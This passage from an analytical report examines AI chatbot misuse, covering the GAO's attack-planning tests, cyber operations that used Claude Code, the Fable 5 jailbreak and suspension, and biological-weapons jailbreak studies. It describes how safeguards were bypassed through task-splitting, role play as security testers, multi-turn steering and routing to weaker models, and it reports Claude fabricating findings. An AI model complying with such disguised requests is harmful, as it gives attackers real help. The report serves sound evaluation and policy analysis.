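The report makes no recommendations. Walsh explained that the GAO usually addresses its recommendations to government agencies, but here it was reviewing private products. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing. The GAO printed written replies from the four companies, which all said their products had improved since the test.

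| Company | Main point about the test | What it says has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No comparison with what a person could do without AI, and different scenarios for different platforms | Added further protections |
| Google | The auditors tested earlier models | Continued to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT often refused or gave safer answers, and the source of some details is unclear | A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses more of the same requests |
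| SpaceXAI | The auditors used paid US accounts, which it considers lower risk than free or foreign ones | Improved its training and moderation, including for hidden criminal intent |

No outsider has confirmed these improvements on the GAO's prompts. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results, which suggests that it could not yet check whether its fixes would have worked. Given SpaceXAI's point, a free account may behave differently, but that is less reassuring about misuse because an attacker in the United States can buy a subscription.

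OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and, according to FedScoop, concluded that three fell short of its policies. It then sent the underlying prompts to GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to those three. Walsh gave a similar breakdown for a company he did not name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third drew harmless answers, a third were refused, and most of the rest were redirected towards something less harmful.

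If OpenAI's count is right, fewer than one response in a hundred broke its rules, and the auditors still got what they wanted. Three bad answers may have been enough, or much of the useful material may have been in answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. In the second case, the plan was a divided task of the kind that safeguards handle badly, and a newer model that refuses the three worst prompts would solve only part of the problem. Under OpenAI's published principles, its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable elsewhere. Walsh, however, said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

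The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) similarly states, with only moderate confidence, that developers are unlikely to be able to make models much safer while keeping them fully useful to legitimate users. Analysts at this American nonprofit tried a jailbreak on three popular platforms in the second half of 2025. The subjects they tested included explosive devices and attacks on infrastructure.

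### Whether the strongest classifiers cover ordinary bombs

Developers guard some subjects more heavily than others. When Anthropic introduced its strictest safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were narrowly aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a category that excludes conventional bombs. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* likewise sets formal capability thresholds only for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Both companies' policies forbid help with ordinary explosives, but that does not mean a dedicated classifier enforces the ban.

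The priorities follow from the scale of the possible harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Each additional classifier also produces false positives, and one for explosives could block legitimate questions from miners, farmers and chemistry students. A developer could reasonably decide that ordinary refusal training is enough for bombs, but then a jailbreak that fails on biology might still succeed on explosives.

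Test results do not settle whether this gap exists in current chatbots. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that NBC News' jailbreak tests of OpenAI models also produced instructions for explosives. But Timm and colleagues, whose mid-2026 test requests included explosives too, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two systems resisted known techniques well, whether because of a classifier or the model's own training. The GAO's anonymised results do not show which layer produced the first refusals or which layer failed afterwards.

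### Is the information public anyway?

Companies often respond to findings like these by saying that the chatbot only repeated what anyone could look up. OpenAI said so after Las Vegas, and SFist reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the same about biology. The GAO largely agrees about the facts. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the details were "not novel" and that many are available on the internet.

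However, the platforms also suggested targets, methods and, in three of the four tests, timing, and they combined these into a plan that a person could follow. A search engine can return each piece, but the searcher has to know what to look for, discard what is wrong and fit the rest together. The GAO says that the platforms did this work in hours when it could have taken weeks or months, and that they could raise ideas that basic research would not readily have surfaced. The reply that the information is public does not refute this claim, because a plan made entirely from public facts can still be new and useful.

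The GAO did not measure how much time the chatbots saved, so "weeks or months" is the auditors' estimate. Anthropic objected that without a comparison group using only ordinary sources, the GAO could not tell what the chatbots had added. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The estimate is plausible for someone starting from nothing, but probably too high for someone who already knows the subject. The auditors also used their own experience in the finished plans, which may account for some of the speed.

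An attacker with a plan still has to do the physical work. Walsh pointed out to Cybernews that the AI cannot go to the shop for you, and an attacker who buys materials or visits a target gives other people a chance to notice. Homeland Security News Wire calls the chatbot's refusal a weak first lock whose importance depends on the defences behind it, most of which it says are unfinished.

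## What does the record show for cybercrime?

A cyberattack involves far less physical work than a bombing, since the attacker can do nearly all of it from a keyboard. A model with access to software tools can carry out many of the steps itself. Developers also find it especially hard to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, because much of defending a computer system consists of attacking it.

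### Four categories of cyber use

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses they find. The testers use many of the same methods as criminals, but they have the owner's permission, which a chatbot can't verify from the text of a request. Someone who asks how to get past a login page may therefore be doing their job, whereas there are few innocent reasons to ask for a homemade bomb recipe.

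Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and designs Claude Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one differently.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network as a hired tester | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users |
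| Low-risk dual use | Finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow |

The line between permitted and prohibited uses is not always clear. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, and says it bans them because they could do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign and modifying it is prohibited, but an analyst and a criminal may both start by pasting in the same code.

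Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, so that defenders can repair them, but not ones that only top experts could find. The dividing line changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. When a user asks for some code to be checked, a classifier also can't easily predict how obscure the flaws in that code will be.

These classifiers do not cover much of what the police would call cybercrime, including fraud and scams that involve no malicious software or other hacking. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded activities.

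### Data extortion in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a computer. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

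Claude took part at every stage. It searched for weak points, helped during the intrusions and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work Claude did, but says the model made both tactical and strategic decisions. The safeguards failed because the criminal presented the work as authorised security testing, which Claude could not check.

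Anthropic banned the accounts and passed technical details to its partners. It also began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a new detection method, which suggests that its existing methods were too slow or missed too much. The report does not explain how Anthropic first noticed the operation. It illustrates Claude's contribution with simulated documents, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the real ones. It also says more generally that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training.

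### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger case, which it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

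The attackers built a program around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also used role play, claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage. In one example from the report, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a weakness, developing a way to exploit it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

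The safeguards on individual requests did not stop the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection because it formed a pattern that no single request would have revealed. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations. But there was evidence that the attackers had already handed their access to the victims' networks to other teams. If so, banning the accounts ended the attackers' use of Claude but left that access in place.

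### Criticism of the evidence

Security specialists disagreed about how much the report had established. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that the hardest part was building the program that directed Claude, which people had done. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent covers tactical operations, so it leaves out much of that preparation. Klein thought that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

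Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all standard and that defenders could already detect them. He also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately. A consultant quoted by The Stack dismissed the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had speeded up or how often people had stepped in.

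Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why a Chinese state group would use an American company's closely watched model when it could run one privately. She suggested that the group may have wanted to be seen. Anthropic's summary originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

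These criticisms mostly concern how autonomous and novel the campaign was, so they do little to weaken the finding that attackers got Claude to take part in real intrusions. A company gains from a story about its product's capability, but it has less reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. The case is weaker evidence that circumventing safeguards takes little skill, since GTG-1002 was well resourced and had to build its own tools.

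### Misuse in 2026

A year later, anyone could download software that did much of what GTG-1002's own program did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the operations, AI carried out or directed the work.

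One of them was a Russian-speaking espionage operator whom Anthropic links to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected the operator's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it.

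Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. After breaking into one software provider, an affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates also stole their victims' keys to paid AI services. For about three weeks, they used one of these keys to run further attacks, which shows that an attacker can hide behind a legitimate customer's account.

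All the cyber operations in the report used Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or on Mythos-class models, which it attributes to their safeguards. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the eight months, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

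### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The case for offering Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

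On the evening of 11 June, Amazon warned the administration that its researchers had got past those safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that a series of prompts had produced information useful for cyberattacks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, and competes with it for business customers. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

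Accounts of the next day's events come mainly from unnamed sources on the two sides. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

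The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5. IBTimes UK describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt public access to a commercial AI model.

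### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had turned to export controls as a last resort. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

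The concern was reasonable. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, argues that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose the kind of risks that would lead governments to intervene if they came from another technology. Officials had been told of a way past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model, and they probably could not establish within a day whether the same method would also enable worse misuse.

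Anthropic replied in a statement that evening that the finding was narrow. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models.

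Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Anthropic gave her the report, but her judgement is the closest thing to a publicly available outside opinion on it.

Later tests by Anthropic supported its position. Many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code that Fable 5 had produced for one flaw. If these results are right, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that a less protected chatbot could not provide.

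The exploit code is still harder to dismiss than the rest of the finding. Anthropic described the whole finding as routine defensive work in a borderline area, but its four categories place exploit development under high-risk dual use, which it intends Fable 5's classifiers to block. By that standard, the classifiers failed at part of their task, though the failure was probably harmless here.

In its statement, Anthropic does not deny that it declined to withdraw the model, and its argument against a recall implies that it saw no need to. The officials are the only source for the charge that it also refused to fix the fault. The company did produce a fix within 18 days, but by then the government had forced both models offline.

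An allegation that the model was used from China also remains unproven. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about such access, but that it was unclear which organisation had used the model or how the White House knew. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reported Anthropic's reply that officials had never raised this with the company, which blocks access to its products from inside China.

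### The new classifier and the return

The government restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without an export licence. Over 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government was evidently more comfortable with known organisations using a less protected model than with anybody using a heavily protected one.

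Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier and says it blocks nearly all uses of the technique in the Amazon report. In the few cases that get through, the company says, the model may give information that lacks the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also made the system stricter. Users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

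Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe the tests, so this is the company's summary of a favourable government opinion. If that summary is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order. The opinion and the order are compatible, because a system can resist most attacks and still have a gap.

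The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks. It also started a programme for outside researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks, and proposed a common scale for rating their severity.

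The episode left the rules for future releases unsettled. Reddie points out that export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, but Fable 5 stayed on its hosts' computers and people abroad used it over the internet. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way of approving models.

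### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI soon faced a similar decision. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

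OpenAI decided to release Astra but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It plans to extend access to those capabilities later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. OpenAI has commercial reasons to do so, since it regards sales to companies defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

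OpenAI's own tests suggest why it did not rely on refusals alone. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one prohibited request in twelve. The refusal rate does not show how useful the remaining answers would have been to an attacker, though with a model this capable, even a few useful ones could matter.

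Misuse for cybercrime is hard to prevent because a company usually has to guess from each request whether the user has permission. Limiting access to customers whose identity and work the company has checked removes the need to guess. But the checks work only while the approved customer controls the account, and the ShinyHunters affiliates had already shown that attackers can steal a customer's access and use it for weeks.

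## What does the record show for biological weapons?

As in cybersecurity, a legitimate scientist and an attacker may ask the same questions about biology, but the possible harm is much greater. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) counts only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small, and reports that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely. However, an effective weapon could kill millions of people, so developers give this subject some of their heaviest protection.

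### When developers raised their protection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers that screen for requests about biological weapons. Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution and linked them to the model's improved results in the company's evaluations.

OpenAI's risk framework has a "High" level for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were below this level. By June it expected some of o3's successors to reach it, as Fortune (2025) reported. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, and later the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI switched on the extra safeguards for GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could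 give a novice this much help.

OpenAI's protections for biology include refusal training, conversation monitoring, and looser limits for approved researchers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also announced additional safeguards in 2025. But the companies kept some older models available, so for a time ChatGPT users could choose between a model that OpenAI rated High and one it did not.

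### NBC's test of one jailbreak

In *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025), NBC News reported that it had tried a single, simple jailbreak on four OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of answers to harmful questions, including some about biological weapons. The results for these models differed sharply from those for the flagship, GPT-5, so the choice of model could matter a great deal.

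| Model | How people could use it | Requests on which the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's flagship model | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | In ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | In ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | As free downloads | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

The percentages cover a mixture of harmful requests, including one about defrauding a bank, so they are not success rates for biology. The result for GPT-5 is also based on only 20 trials. A model that complied with one request in seven on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance, (6/7)²⁰, of refusing all 20. GPT-5 was clearly much more resistant than the others, but 20 refusals don't show that the jailbreak never works on it.

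ChatGPT also switched users automatically from GPT-5 to a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, when they reached a message limit. The limit was ten messages in five hours for free users and 160 messages in three hours for Plus subscribers. An attacker whom GPT-5 had refused could keep sending messages until the switch, then try again with GPT-5-mini.

NBC asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons that oss-120b gave after being jailbroken. Many individual steps appeared correct to her, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work together as a complete set of instructions.

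NBC had sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August. OpenAI replied that such requests broke its usage policies, that repeat offenders might lose their accounts, and that it was constantly refining its models. NBC withheld the prompt because OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem in several of the models. A beginner with the prompt could have got answers from those models on a wide range of dangerous subjects, even after OpenAI had learned of the technique.

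NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama (Meta's model) and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined. This is good evidence that they resisted that prompt, but little evidence of how they would respond to other techniques.

### The experts' transcripts

In April 2026, the New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had given it. Most did not involve an elaborate jailbreak. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, which searches for material and writes long reports, for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It returned 8,000 words, which the scientist said were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

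Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often just asked as a scientist interested in viruses. Gemini ranked threats to the livestock industry by economic damage. Claude gave him a recipe for a new rodent toxin, which he thought a biologist could adapt fairly easily for use on people. ChatGPT refused to help model the spread of biological material, then modelled how pollen would travel over a large city.

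The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, whose opinions varied on how dangerous they were. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who used to work in one of the country's most secure laboratories, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but he too was worried about experienced people using AI.

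The companies said that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats to be public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that the pollen example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

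Google's change suggests that it found at least some answers unacceptable, though not necessarily those in Esvelt's chats. But it is hard to tell from the transcripts how often safeguards fail, because the experts chose which conversations to share and the Times does not report how many similar requests the chatbots refused. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants the companies to restrict far more biological information to approved users. His background also makes his results harder to interpret, because a chatbot that answers a virologist's technical questions may be working as its developer intended.

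The Times also tried a standard jailbreak itself and got ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus. The virus had featured in a 2023 demonstration, in which Esvelt used ChatGPT's instructions to collect the unassembled components of a pathogen and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company regularly monitored for such vulnerabilities.

Another of the paper's tests shows how access to an older model can weaken a new safeguard. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude to stop it from discussing a particular threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about the microbe involved, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an earlier version, which then described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to a crop. Sanderford said the company offered the older model on purpose because it was less likely to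 provide harmful information. That policy is reasonable in general, and Anthropic later used a similar one for Fable 5, but it failed here because the older model had enough information to answer.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the Times that in the summer of 2025 a chatbot explained to him how to make a pathogen resistant to treatment and then planned an attack to kill as many people as possible. An AI company had hired him to test the product before its release, so its customers never used that version. The company later added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient.

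### Hundreds of users and no report to the police

The evidence so far comes from testers, but in July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on what appear to have been ordinary users. According to a summary on the technology site Gizmodo, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons the previous summer. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

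Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the experts had judged some answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees said that high school biology students could have followed some of the guides. The published summaries don't mention a jailbreak, and they don't establish how many of the hundreds of users got a dangerous answer or how many had violent intentions. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have come from people testing the systems.

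OpenAI's risk rating of the model is also somewhat unclear. The Decoder reports that the company lowered GPT-5's rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), another summary of the Journal's article, mentions only that OpenAI rated GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 as High. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI rated GPT-5 as High at launch and may have changed the rating later. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

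OpenAI closed the accounts but did not notify the police. It says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, and that its models are designed to decline harmful requests. IBTimes UK notes that US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests. A bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, but the bill may not apply to a single user's questions.

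The account closures show that OpenAI's monitoring caught at least some of what its refusals had missed. But someone with serious intentions would lose little from a ban that the police never heard about, and could open another account, as the attacker in Canada did.

In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already accessible online. As with the bombers in the United States, the published account includes no claim that he circumvented a safeguard.

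### Where Cisco's 88 per cent comes from

The Journal's article also described tests by Cisco, an American networking company that sells security products for AI systems. Constantin reports that its researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. The headline includes the phrase "attack success rates hit 88%", which readers could easily take to mean that 88 per cent of attempts to obtain biological weapons information succeeded.

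The figure almost certainly comes from a broader study Cisco had published in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models with requests for many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity. It compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table gives attack success rates for five of the 15 models.

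| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The 88 per cent figure combines all kinds of harm and applies to one version of Grok, which was not among the three chatbots in the biological test. In most categories of harm, each model faced only five attacks, so the study can't give a reliable figure for any one model on any one dangerous subject. The study also relies on Cisco's own grading to label attacks as successful, and the report did not recheck that grading.

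Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a company may add to a finished product. A consumer app could therefore resist attacks better, particularly on biology, where developers have concentrated their classifiers. Most of the models were easier to attack over several turns, which fits the earlier evidence that refusals weaken in long conversations, but three Amazon models became harder to attack.

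Cisco has an interest in showing that companies need more security testing, so readers have reason to check its definitions, though not to dismiss its numbers. The report states most of its limitations openly, and the headlines were more misleading than the study.

### Researchers who hid their purpose

In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse that covers the recent cyber operations and includes five case studies on biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The people involved got around controls that keep users in certain regions from reaching Claude. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that they also disguised the purpose of their research.

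The clearest example is in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In May 2026 a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful. Such work, known as gain-of-function research, can contribute to vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic was concerned partly because it could tell that the scientist intended the research to take place at a military research institute. The company closed the accounts in the cases Volz reports and strengthened its safeguards.

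Anthropic did not claim to have caught anyone making a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the scientist meant to weaponise the research. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and institutions, partly because of this uncertainty. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He may be right, but Anthropic did not draw that conclusion in its published findings.

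These users had little need for a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. An experienced scientist can ask for help with a grant application in normal professional language and leave out the part that would cause alarm. Anthropic makes the same point when it explains the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, citing captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

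Volz does not report how much useful help Claude gave before Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic said its 2025 evaluations found that its models could not yet assist meaningfully with dangerous biological research. It said its current models are more capable, so it has tightened its restrictions on a wide range of dual-use questions. If its assessment is right, an attacker whose disguise succeeded would get more useful help now than a year earlier.

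### Protected and less protected models

Known jailbreaks have worked much better on lightly protected models. NBC's prompt usually succeeded with o4-mini, which OpenAI had placed below its High level, but it never succeeded in 20 attempts with GPT-5. The extra safeguards probably explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because GPT-5 was also a newer model with a new kind of safety training. NBC's test could not separate these effects.

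Training evidently matters a good deal even without an external filter. In Cisco's tests, attacks over several turns succeeded between 11 and 16 per cent of the time against the Claude models and nearly three quarters of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. In FAR.AI's tests of complete systems, Anthropic's model was also far more resistant than Google's. The two groups tested different versions with different methods, so their agreement suggests that much of the variation reflects how much effort each developer has put into its safeguards.

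Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard. OpenAI said safety was especially important for its two open models, but NBC's jailbreak worked on them 97 per cent of the time. In September 2026 the BBC reported findings about the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi models from Mindgard, another company that sells AI security services. Moonshot has released Kimi models as open weights, so fixes in new versions won't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Pearl suggests that today's most dangerous capabilities could reach uncensored models in perhaps two years. If that guess is right, strong safeguards on hosted chatbots can keep such help out of reach for only about that long.

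Strong safeguards have been less effective against people who present dangerous questions as ordinary research. Esvelt's questions and the grant application would have looked normal coming from a university laboratory. Stricter refusals also tend to block legitimate researchers. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak.

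Esvelt and Weber both prefer trusted access, in which only approved researchers can use the most sensitive capabilities. The company would still have to establish who the customer is and where they work, and the users in Anthropic's cases had already got past its regional controls.

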